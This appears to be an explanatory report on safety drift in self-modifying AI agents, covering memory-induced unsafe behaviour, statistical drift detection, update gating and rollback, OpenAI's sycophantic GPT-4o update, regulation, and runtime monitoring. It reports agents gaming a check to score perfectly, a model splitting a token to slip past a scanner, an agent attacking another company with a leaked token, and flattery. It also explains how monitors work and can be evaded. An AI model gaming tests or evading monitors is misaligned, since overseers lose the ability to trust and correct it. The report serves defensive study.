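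The figure fell to 51.4% when the agent was told to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. In the coding agent, the same instruction raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. The instruction is therefore worth adding to the prompt, but it recovered less than a third of the refusals the coding agent had lost.

### Agents that met only harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of learning without an attacker. The researchers kept the weights of seven models fixed and let the models build up a memory from harmless tasks only, either on websites or in a simulated household. In the main version, a program called ReasoningBank turned each finished task into a short lesson and gave the agent the three most relevant lessons at the start of each new task. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured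 how many harmful instructions the agent would carry out.

In all seven models that number rose early and stayed high, and in longer runs, of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. A longer prompt can by itself change how a model behaves, so the researchers checked whether the lessons were to blame by removing them and padding the instructions to the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out.

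| Model | Before learning | With lessons | With padding instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Padding made almost no difference, so the lessons caused nearly all of the rise. *MemEvoBench* (2026), another set of tests, also linked memory to unsafe behaviour, which dropped substantially when the researchers took the agents' memory away. Most of the agents in the table were far from safe to begin with.

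### Why harmless lessons do harm

A lesson from a finished task describes how to get something done, but rarely when to stop. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which a lesson had made a safe response unsafe and found two main patterns. Some lessons described an action that is fine in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Others only reinforced a general routine, such as opening a container and putting something inside, that works equally well with a dangerous object. Giving the agent more lessons at a time made it less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

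In a third pattern, agents had previously failed at a harmful task only because they wrote their commands in the wrong format, and the lessons corrected the format. This explained 5% of GPT-4o's unsafe turns on the web and 38.9% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's in the household. Some of the apparent loss of safety is therefore a gain in skill, though the resulting actions are no less harmful.

The way agents choose which memories to keep adds to the problem. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule as keeping a strategy whenever its task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ is above some threshold $\delta$. This rule sets a minimum for usefulness but not for safety.

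One remedy is to let the agent remember its refusals as well. Zhao and colleagues tried this by mixing 50 harmful tasks into the agent's work. Memories of refusing these tasks largely stopped the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent also started refusing harmless requests. Memories of carrying out the harmful tasks made its behaviour steadily less safe.

### Where safety held up

Other experiments found much less drift, or none. Cheng and colleagues also gave agents only harmless tasks, and they used ReasoningBank with a newer model, GPT-5.2. They measured the percentage of answers that met whichever standards of safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness applied to the type of work. After learning from coding tasks, the score was practically unchanged, at 84.4% compared with 84.6% before. It fell slightly in science, from 81.3% to 79.8%, and in mathematics, from 69.0% to 67.3%,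 but in work with software tools it fell from 75.8% to 58.1%. With a different memory method, the science score rose from 71.4% to 78.2%. Whether and how much behaviour drifts therefore depends on the work, the memory method and the model, and drift can also improve behaviour.

GPT-5.2 also completed fewer of those tool tasks with a memory (44.8%) than without one (48.6%), so the memory made the agent less effective as well as less trustworthy. An operator would have had good reason to switch the memory off even without caring about safety.

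Cheng and colleagues developed a method that attaches a warning about possible risks to each memory and lowers the rank of memories that contributed to failures. With this method, the score for tool work fell by 3.4 points, from 76.2% to 72.8%, compared with 17.7 points without it.

A stricter approach is to check what an agent saves. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store procedures as reusable "skills". In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends the settings files on his computer, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts on a new machine, and the agent sets up the leak again. In their safeguard, one program marks unsafe passages in a new skill and another deletes or narrows them without adding text. The safeguard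 also ranks skills by usefulness minus risk whenever the agent looks for one. It reduced the rate of harm in later, benign tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%. However, half of the agents' learning tasks were malicious, so the experiment is better evidence about containing a bad lesson than about drift without an attacker.

Retraining a model's weights can also change its behaviour fairly little. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 aspects of their behaviour, from refusing harmful requests to accepting correction. Training on worked answers moved the scores by 4.96 points on average, about as often for the better as for the worse. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the problems itself and a program checks the results, moved them by only 1.53 points. *Breaking the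 Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found no loss of safety from this kind of reinforcement learning.

That is hard to reconcile with Absolute-Zero, which also rewards a model for answers that a program can check. One explanation may be that Absolute-Zero lets the model invent its own problems, while Elcock and colleagues chose theirs. Another may be that several of the Absolute-Zero models were base models without the usual safety training, so they had less to keep their behaviour from drifting. Nobody has yet tested these explanations separately.

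Elcock and colleagues also tested an anchor, a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the original model's output. The strongest setting cut the average shift from training on worked answers from 4.68 points to 2.29. It limited improvements as well as damage, because the penalty depends only on distance.

### How far this carries over to commercial systems

The direction of these results probably carries over to real use better than their size. Seven models from four developers drifted the same way in the study by Zhao and colleagues, and the cause they found, a memory full of completed tasks, is not unique to their set-up. The percentages are less certain to carry over because they come from simulated websites and households, and often from research software without the filters and permission checks that a company might add. Most of the models are also well behind today's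 best. Zhao and colleagues warn that real agents may go on learning for far longer than 800 steps, with unknown results.

Mao and colleagues came closer to commercial practice by testing two products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, alongside two other agents. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into later work. But every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, rather than the models Anthropic and OpenAI supply, so the results are about the software around the model.

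Commercial models change under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues questioned ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such a change may come from a new version rather than from learning, as when a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. A customer therefore has to measure drift in the actual product, whatever its cause.

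### Repeating the same test

The simplest way to measure drift is to ask a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and compare the share of unsafe answers. But a model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan notes that when researchers put the same questions twice to the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers changed, respectively. A rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 2% between two tests may therefore be due to chance.

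Kaplan's remedy is to test an unchanged model against itself first. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise, and only a difference larger than this noise counts as drift. Each of the main tests had 30 questions, each in six wordings. The smallest shift that a single comparison could reliably detect was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the right answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. A better judge of the answers would barely help, since most of the noise came from the models.

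An average over many kinds of question can also hide drift. In Kaplan's first trial, a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice became clearly more self-interested, but its overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change.

The settings of the test matter even more. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its share of good answers on the self-interest questions was 1.2 points lower than for a version trained on correct advice, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its test and then misbehave in a cheaper configuration. A drift test should cover every setting that customers use.

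### Comparing inputs and outputs

Another approach looks at everything that goes into or comes out of a system and asks whether the mix has changed. Suppose that a shop's agent used to answer a question in 80% of cases, send a replacement in 15% and give a refund in 5%. This month the figures are 70%, 12% and 18%. A common measure of the distance between two such distributions is half the sum of the differences:

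$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(10+3+13) = 13 \text{ points}$$

Restoring the old mix would require changing 13% of this month's actions. The method's main advantage is that no one had to decide in advance to watch refunds.

For text, researchers turn each answer into a number, such as a toxicity score, and compare the scores before and after a change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that checks answers one at a time and raises an alarm once the evidence of a change is strong enough. It keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit and tolerates changes too small to matter. The test needed hundreds of prompts to detect a change.

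An agent's mix of actions can change because its inputs changed, even if the agent itself did not. If the shop sold a bad batch of kettles, 18% refunds may be right. Monitoring therefore has to track the inputs too, and the comparison has to account for them. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of software that reads chest X-rays, adjusted the expected number of findings for the patients' age and sex, because an older group of patients will have more disease whatever the software does. It did not adjust for anything else about the patients, so a change in how sick they were, for example, could still look like drift.

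Sending the same request to two versions of the agent removes the input problem. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses such paired runs to find out how an agent's memory affects its behaviour. It first checks whether the next action differs in the tool used, the details passed to it or the order of steps. It then checks separately whether the difference affected security or the result of the task. Separating these checks is useful because an agent can change without becoming worse, for example by reaching the same harmless result in a new way.

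### Adding up small changes

Each of these methods produces a number at every test. The remaining problem is when to raise the alarm. A fixed limit catches large jumps but can miss a small rise that persists. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a solution for factories, the cumulative sum test, which adds up small excesses over time:

$$S = \max(0,\ \text{previous } S + x - \text{baseline} - k)$$

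Here $x$ is the latest result and $k$ is an allowance for noise. An alarm sounds when $S$ reaches a limit $h$.

Suppose a healthy agent gives 1% unsafe answers, $k$ is 1 point and $h$ is 5 points. While the agent stays healthy, a typical test contributes $1-1-1=-1$, and $S$ remains at or near zero. If the rate then rises to 3%, each test contributes $3-1-1=1$, so $S$ goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the alarm sounds at the fifth test. A rule that fires only when a single result is above 4% would miss this rise, because each result is only 3%.

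The formula resets to zero so that a long run of good results cannot build up a negative sum that hides later bad ones. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a negative sum only means that recent results look normal. The best $k$ is half the shift one wants to detect, so a $k$ of 1 point suits a rise of 2 points. A rise to 1.8% would contribute $-0.2$ per test, and this chart would probably miss it for a very long time.

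Real results bounce around, and this changes the comparison a little. If each test has 100 questions and the answers are independent, the averages are as follows:

| Alarm rule | Tests needed to notice a rise to 3% | Tests between false alarms at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $S$ reaches 3 | 3.4 | 160 |
| $S$ reaches 5 | 5.4 | 2,000 |
| One result above 4% | 5.5 | 290 |

With so few questions, the simple rule eventually fires because luck sometimes pushes a result above 4%. It is about as fast as the cumulative sum with a limit of 5, but gives seven times as many false alarms. With 1,000 questions, luck affects the results less, so the simple rule needs about 33 tests to fire, while the cumulative sum still needs between five and six.

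In the table, lowering the limit from 5 to 3 detects drift two tests sooner but makes false alarms about 13 times as frequent. For a shop with one agent and a weekly test, that means a false alarm every three years, which is negligible. A company that runs 500 separately learning copies would get about three a week instead of one a month. A delay of five weekly tests means more than a month of unnecessary refunds, which a shop can survive, but it would be far too long for an agent that handles medical records.

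Hospitals already have some experience with these charts. The X-ray study used them to detect when the software reported too many or too few findings. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* applied one to inputs, by measuring how far new cough recordings had moved from the original data and adding up the changes. In both cases the chart shows only that something has shifted. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* stresses that people then have to find out whether the cause lies in the model or in the data, and decide what to do.

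The cumulative sum has little advantage for sudden collapses, such as the refund agent's at round 60. A jump from 1% to 20% would trigger any of these rules at the next test, so the speed of detection depends on how soon that test comes. It makes sense to use a simple limit for large jumps alongside a cumulative sum for small ones, and to test more often when an agent learns quickly.

### Why a fixed test goes stale

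Evaluators have to ask the same questions every time to get comparable results, but those questions gradually stop representing what the system does. A test from January has no questions about payments if the agent only learned to make payments in June. Customers and their requests also change.

An agent that learns from all its work will also learn from the test unless someone prevents it, and may then remember the approved answers. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by freezing each agent's memory during testing. Developers can accidentally cause a similar problem by fixing whatever the test finds, so that the model improves on those questions but not elsewhere. Kaplan describes an experiment in which extra safety training on chat questions made a misaligned model look fine in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A model may also recognize a test and behave better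 during it. Kaplan looked for signs of this and found none, but could not rule it out.

Drift can also return after a repair. Chen and colleagues point out that a good score right after a fix doesn't show whether the problem is gone or only dormant, because a bad lesson may survive in another memory or script and come back once the agent resumes learning. Testing therefore has to continue after the fix for longer than the agent usually takes to reuse an old memory.

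New questions solve part of this, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A developer who has kept a copy of the original system can put the new questions to both versions. If the original gives 1% unsafe answers and the current one gives 3%, the system has drifted. If both give 3%, the new questions are harder. The original should stay the reference for as long as possible, because if a team resets its baseline after every approved update, the system can become slightly less safe each time without the change showing up in the results.

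## Testing a change before it goes live, and undoing it afterwards

The agents in the drift experiments got worse partly because whatever they learned took effect at once. A developer can instead require each new lesson, script or set of weights to pass tests before it takes effect, and keep the old version in case a bad update passes.

### The path of one update

Suppose the refund agent, after a run of good ratings, drafts a rule for itself to offer a refund whenever a customer sounds annoyed. In *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents that revise their own settings, every such draft comes with a short form that names the component that would change, the past events behind the change, its intended effect, and the version to return to if it goes wrong. Without this record, an engineer looking into the refunds three months later would have to guess where the rule came from.

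The developer then tests the draft against the current version, checking both that it solves the original problem and that it doesn't break anything that worked before. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote new rules for themselves after failures. When possible, a separate program replayed up to three recorded failures and up to two recorded successes with the new rule in force. It accepted the rule only if at least one failure improved and no score fell by 5 points or more. The program rejected 383 rules after these replays, including 211 that had solved the original problem but damaged something that used to work. Because it replayed so few successes each time, it probably let through other rules with side effects. The whole system cost 72% more than running the agent alone and took 1.7 to 7 times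 as long, a delay that would matter more for answering the phone than for answering email.

It helps to write the tests before anyone proposes the change, so that the system cannot choose its own target. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) recommends this, along with rerunning every earlier test on every change. In the system it describes, the collection grew from 122 tests to 563. But *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that such tests protect only the skills they cover. For example, if no test counted refunds, the refund rule would pass any number of questions about kettles.

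Approval should come from outside the part of the system that proposed the change. In *RegenHarness*, the program that drafts updates isn't allowed to loosen the test they must pass. A company with 500 separately learning copies can't have a person read every draft, but it can reserve human review for the riskier ones. Chen and colleagues suggest running the old and new versions through a fixed set of situations. If the new version does its job equally well but has wider access to tools or has stopped asking for confirmation, the developer should narrow the update, quarantine it or send it to a person.

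An approved update first goes to a small share of users, in what engineers call a canary release. This can reveal problems that the tests missed, if those problems are common enough. If the update causes a serious error once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one. The trial would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to recognise the error. Robots need an extra stage. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends moving from simulated tests to physical trials within strict limits, because rolling back the software cannot repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper.

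If the trial goes well, the developer extends the update in steps, perhaps to a tenth of users and then to everyone. The previous version should stay ready to run throughout.

### What a rollback has to restore

For an ordinary chatbot, undoing a change means loading the old weights and instructions. A self-modifying agent also has memory, tools and settings, including its workflow and permissions, and all these parts have to be compatible. An old version of a robot's grasping program may not work with a newer model or memory format, so *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends saving and restoring the whole matching set. An office agent has the same problem if an old script calls a tool that has since been renamed.

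Restoring only the part of a system where a problem began can leave the problem in place. Suppose the refund agent saved the lesson "refunds earn good ratings" in March, summarised it in a guide for new copies in April, and wrote a script that offers refunds automatically in May. Deleting the March entry would not change the agent's behaviour, because the guide and the script no longer depend on it. Chen and colleagues describe this as the central difficulty of rollback. They list places to search, including summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans and documents shared with others. One attack in their survey, SkillJack, produces a skill that remains after someone deletes the record it came from.

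They recommend freezing the suspect material and tracing what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed for tracing. A developer can repair only the affected material it finds, so an honest report of a rollback would list what the developer repaired and tested, and what it could not reach. Researchers have done little to measure how well rollback works. Chen and colleagues compared twelve groups of safety benchmarks and studies and found that none tested rollback directly, though two tested it partly.

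Restoring a full copy of the agent from before March would avoid most of the tracing, but it would throw away everything useful the agent had learned since, and it would not remove the guide from other agents that had already read it. The developer also has to keep copies for longer than it takes to notice a problem. In the earlier example of a slow drift, the alarm came at the fifth weekly test. A developer that deletes copies after 30 days might by then have only copies that had already drifted.

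O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list milder options for a developer that isn't ready to roll back, including blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests, switching off a feature and forbidding certain uses, with full withdrawal as the last resort. They advise companies to arrange substitutes for their customers in advance, because a hospital or an energy company may depend on the system by the time it fails. They also warn that small updates to a released model may never be assessed for risk. These measures all require the developer to control access to the model, so they don't work on copies that people have already downloaded.

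### Proof or test scores

How much evidence should an update need? The strictest answer comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, which describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The program starts with a set of axioms, formal statements describing its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function $u$ that measures future success. It searches through possible rewrites and possible proofs until it finds a proof that

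$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

and then it makes the change. Keeping the present code includes the option of going on searching for a better rewrite. The comparison therefore counts the value of waiting, as in Arrow and Fisher's example of the valley, and a rewrite that passes is the best one available given the axioms and $u$.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements are unprovable in principle, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The practical obstacle is larger. To prove that a new refund rule helps, the machine would need axioms about how customers behave, which nobody has and better theorem provers would not supply. A proof also covers only what $u$ measures. If $u$ counted only customer ratings, a machine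 might correctly prove that it should give everyone a refund.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead of proof to judge changes. The system began with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The copy then tried 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it tried 50 more, and the most promising agents went on to 200. The underlying model's weights stayed the same.

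The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. In a side experiment, one agent got a perfect score by getting around the check instead of solving the problem.

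The archive kept every agent that could still edit code, including those that scored worse than their parents. The best agent's lineage included two such drops in score, so a rule that rejected every drop would have ruled out that lineage. A version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. Bad versions did little harm because they ran in isolation with time limits, and every change was recorded so that it could be undone. A shop could search in the same way, as long as its customers dealt only with versions that had passed a stricter test.

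Some newer systems do not separate making a change from using it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. This leaves no natural pause to test the new tool on other tasks.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) proposes accepting an update only if it passes a statistical test, a standard less strict than proof but stricter than comparing raw scores. The test keeps the chance of ever accepting an update that doesn't help below a limit set in advance. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared two versions of this method with simpler and looser ones. Each method judged 30 proposed updates in a row, in 30 separate runs. One of the strict versions never accepted an update, and the other accepted three. A rule that accepted any update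 with a higher score was too lenient. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted brought no real improvement, because there were so few test questions that many of the higher scores were luck.

The paper's own method, TRUST, limits the share of bad updates among those accepted, which is easier than avoiding every bad update. It works like a series of bets. Each candidate starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the candidate does well against the current version on a test question and shrinks when it does badly. TRUST accepts the candidate if the stake reaches a set target. With the default settings, the first target is 100, and a candidate that is at least 10 points worse than the current version has at most a 1% chance of reaching it. If TRUST accepts the first candidate, the target for the next one falls to 50, because a single bad update is a smaller share of a larger number of accepted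 updates.

Only 2.78% of the updates that TRUST accepted failed to bring an improvement. Its average final gain was about 24.8 points, not much more than the 23.6 points from the simple rule of accepting every higher score. But the largest drop during a run averaged 5 points with the simple rule and only 0.05 points with TRUST. Such drops hardly matter in a laboratory search, but in a live product the users would have had to work with the worse versions.

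The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates will each lower the score by 10 points or more. It does not limit how many updates can lower the score by 9 points.

### How small losses add up

An approval rule might let each update score up to one percentage point lower than the version before it, which may be sensible if the update is cheaper or faster. But a system that starts at 90% can then fall to 70% over 20 updates without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

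Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for software that diagnoses patients. An update had to improve either recall or the false alarm rate and worsen the other by no more than 5 points. In one simulation, each proposed version made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. Each step looked like a reasonable trade, but after two steps both measures were worse. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the recall of the last approved version.

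| Approval rule | Steadily worse proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the original stops the slide, because no approved update can then score more than one margin below the starting point. But it doesn't protect later gains. With a 5-point margin, a system that has climbed from 70% to 80% could drop to 65% and still pass. Only the comparison with every approved version did well in both simulations. The comparison should therefore include the original, as it should when measuring drift, along with later versions that perform better.

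The stricter rule is slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average recall over the whole run was about 75% under this rule, 77% when each proposal was compared with the latest version, and 79% when every proposal was accepted. The rule can also fail when conditions change. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times, average recall was 68.7% under the strict rule and 71.2% with no updates at all. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this harder case, where the patients or the data shift over time.

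An agent can also get worse over many updates even when no single update causes the decline. In one of the runs by Tayebati and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna collected rules that had each passed the test. As the number of rules in force rose from 13 to 70, the agent went from 1.7 points ahead of an agent without rules to 1.6 points behind. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well. A second check, which reran old failures with all the rules in force, missed the decline because it looked for drops of 5 points in a single case, and this loss was small and spread over many cases. A check that adds up small changes, as the cumulative sum test does, would be a better way to look for such a decline.

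### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure of this process occurred when OpenAI retrained its own product, with no self-modification involved. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

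The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The model had learned much the same behavior as the refund agent, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

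The update had gone through most of the steps described above. It did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company decided that the good results outweighed the testers' impression. It later called this the wrong decision.

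The limited release was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the training had just taught the model to give answers that users liked. A trial with ten times as many people would probably have given the same result. The testers' unease was the only signal that didn't depend on ratings. Most updates will feel odd to somebody, so a company shouldn't cancel one every time a tester is uneasy, but a day or two spent finding out what bothered these testers would have been a small delay.

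By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. This rollback was relatively easy, since the old weights were intact and the fault lay in the new ones, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

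OpenAI then changed its process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics were good. It added tests for flattery, planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give early feedback, and promised to announce even small updates. The new tests should catch the same fault if it recurs. Letting testers' impressions stop a release is probably more useful, because it may also catch faults that nobody has written a test for.

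### Rules for products that change

In the United States, companies traditionally had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making an important change to approved medical software. This requirement suits a pacemaker better than a program that could improve every month. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies describe future changes, and the method for checking them, in the first application. Feng and colleagues noted that the proposal didn't specify how such a method should work, and that companies have sometimes changed products mainly to hinder competitors or keep prices high.

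In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA legal authority to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks the company to describe the planned changes, explain how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each change, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. If a change fails the planned tests, the company should record the failure and leave the change out. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

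An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software tells a nurse or doctor without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. Its maker included a change plan in the application, so the FDA could consider later improvements together with the original product.

A plan works best when the company can say in advance what would count as a good result. Feng and colleagues discuss ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It has a recall of 87% and a false alarm rate of 11%. Its maker could plan to retrain it on more scans and require every new version to match those figures. Adding information from patients' health records would be harder to plan for, because hospitals change what they record.

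The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. The provider must also limit the risk that such systems learn from their own biased output. If another company makes a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's duties.

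A hiring program needs no new assessment if it adjusts every month how much weight it gives to work experience, within limits that its provider documented. It probably needs one if it starts to use applicants' home addresses, which nobody planned, and this makes it discriminate. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't require that a person made the change, so a self-modifying system could apparently make such a modification to itself.

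Once these rules apply, the EU will rely more on companies than the FDA does. For most kinds of high-risk system, including hiring software, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the plan for future changes. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models are looser still. They suggest that a company that modifies another company's model should take on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, because the coding agent that became much more likely to write malware had only saved some notes, which took no training.

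### Changes nobody foresaw

Both sets of rules ask companies to predict how their products will change. That is reasonable for a program that retrains on more scans, but the rules are harder to apply to an agent that writes its own tools, because such an agent is useful partly for finding solutions its developer did not think of.

One solution is to hold every unplanned change for review, which is roughly what the FDA does. This is safe as long as someone can tell that a change is unplanned, which can be difficult with a self-modifying agent. For example, a plan might sensibly let the agent save notes about past customers, and the agent might then note that refunds earn good ratings. The plan would allow this note even though no one had foreseen its effect.

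Limits on results handle unforeseen changes better than lists of permitted changes do. A shop that caps refunds at 6% of cases, and requires a person to approve any exception, doesn't have to foresee how its agent might start giving too many. The cap works equally well whether the cause is a bad memory, a faulty script or a sycophantic model. Limits on the agent's access have the same advantage, because an agent without access to the payment system can't misuse it, whatever it learns.

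But someone still has to think of the right quantity to limit. Before April 2025, OpenAI could have set strict minimum scores for accuracy and for refusing dangerous requests, and the flattering version of GPT-4o might have met them all. Feng and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for medical software, in which an automatic rule approves routine updates and experts carry out a full review every couple of years. Two years is far too long for an agent that changes every week. A review after a certain number of updates, or whenever the agent gains a new tool, would make more sense, and reviewers should be free to look for problems that nobody has listed in advance.

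## Watching what a system does in use

Once an update is live, people depend on monitoring to notice that it has gone wrong. A cap on refunds works only if something counts the refunds, and a reviewer can find unlisted problems only by looking at what the system has done. Monitoring can fail because nobody collected the right information or because people decide that a true alarm doesn't matter. Both failures happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

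### What a monitor can observe

According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a monitor can usually draw on the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output and the activity inside the model. Newer models also write down their reasoning, which the monitor can use, and users can report problems.

Inputs show what people want from a system and what outside material reaches it. A company can check them before the agent does anything and refuse a request for malware, for example. They reveal little about how the agent has changed, because a question about a kettle looks the same whether or not the agent has learned to hand out refunds. A small model can read most prompts at little expense, but this intrudes heavily on privacy, since people type in their medical problems and their employers' secrets. OpenAI monitors for signs of hacking in the products that use its most capable models. When activity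 looks unsafe, the company may block the output, send the prompt to a less capable model or take action against the user, after both automated and human review.

Outputs show what the user received, including leaked data and flattery, but an agent's final message may be a summary that leaves out most of what happened. Tool actions are more closely tied to harm. The refund agent can promise a refund in a message, but money moves only when it calls the payment tool, and a simple program can count those calls using very few resources.

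Checking actions one at a time can miss a problem because each action can look harmless. OpenAI describes a model that found other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to obtain them. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained an authentication token, a kind of password for programs. The model then split the token into two fragments, which a scanner looking for whole tokens may not recognise. Only a monitor that follows the whole sequence can connect the blocked attempt with the fragments that came next. This takes more storage or computation, because some agents work for days and the monitor has to keep or reread everything they did.

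The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, can reveal an intention before any harm occurs. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that it was attacking another company with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope". An engineer who saw only its network traffic would have had to guess at the purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls monitoring the chain of thought potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But the reasoning can be many times longer than the answer, so another model has to read a lot of text, and that text often repeats private details the user supplied. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) expects more capable models to be harder to monitor this way, so the method may also become less useful.

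Engineers can also watch the numbers that a model calculates internally while it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They record these numbers, $h$, during known good and bad behaviour and fit a small detector, often called a probe, that gives each new token a score:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each internal number and $b$ is a constant. Calculating the score takes very little extra computation, because the model has already calculated $h$ to produce the token. It is also fairly private, because nobody has to read the conversation unless the score is high. When it is high, someone or something still has to find out what the agent did. If a self-modifying system changes its own weights, the internal numbers can shift, and a detector fitted to the old version may give wrong scores for the new one. The system's owner should therefore recheck the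 detectors after every such update.

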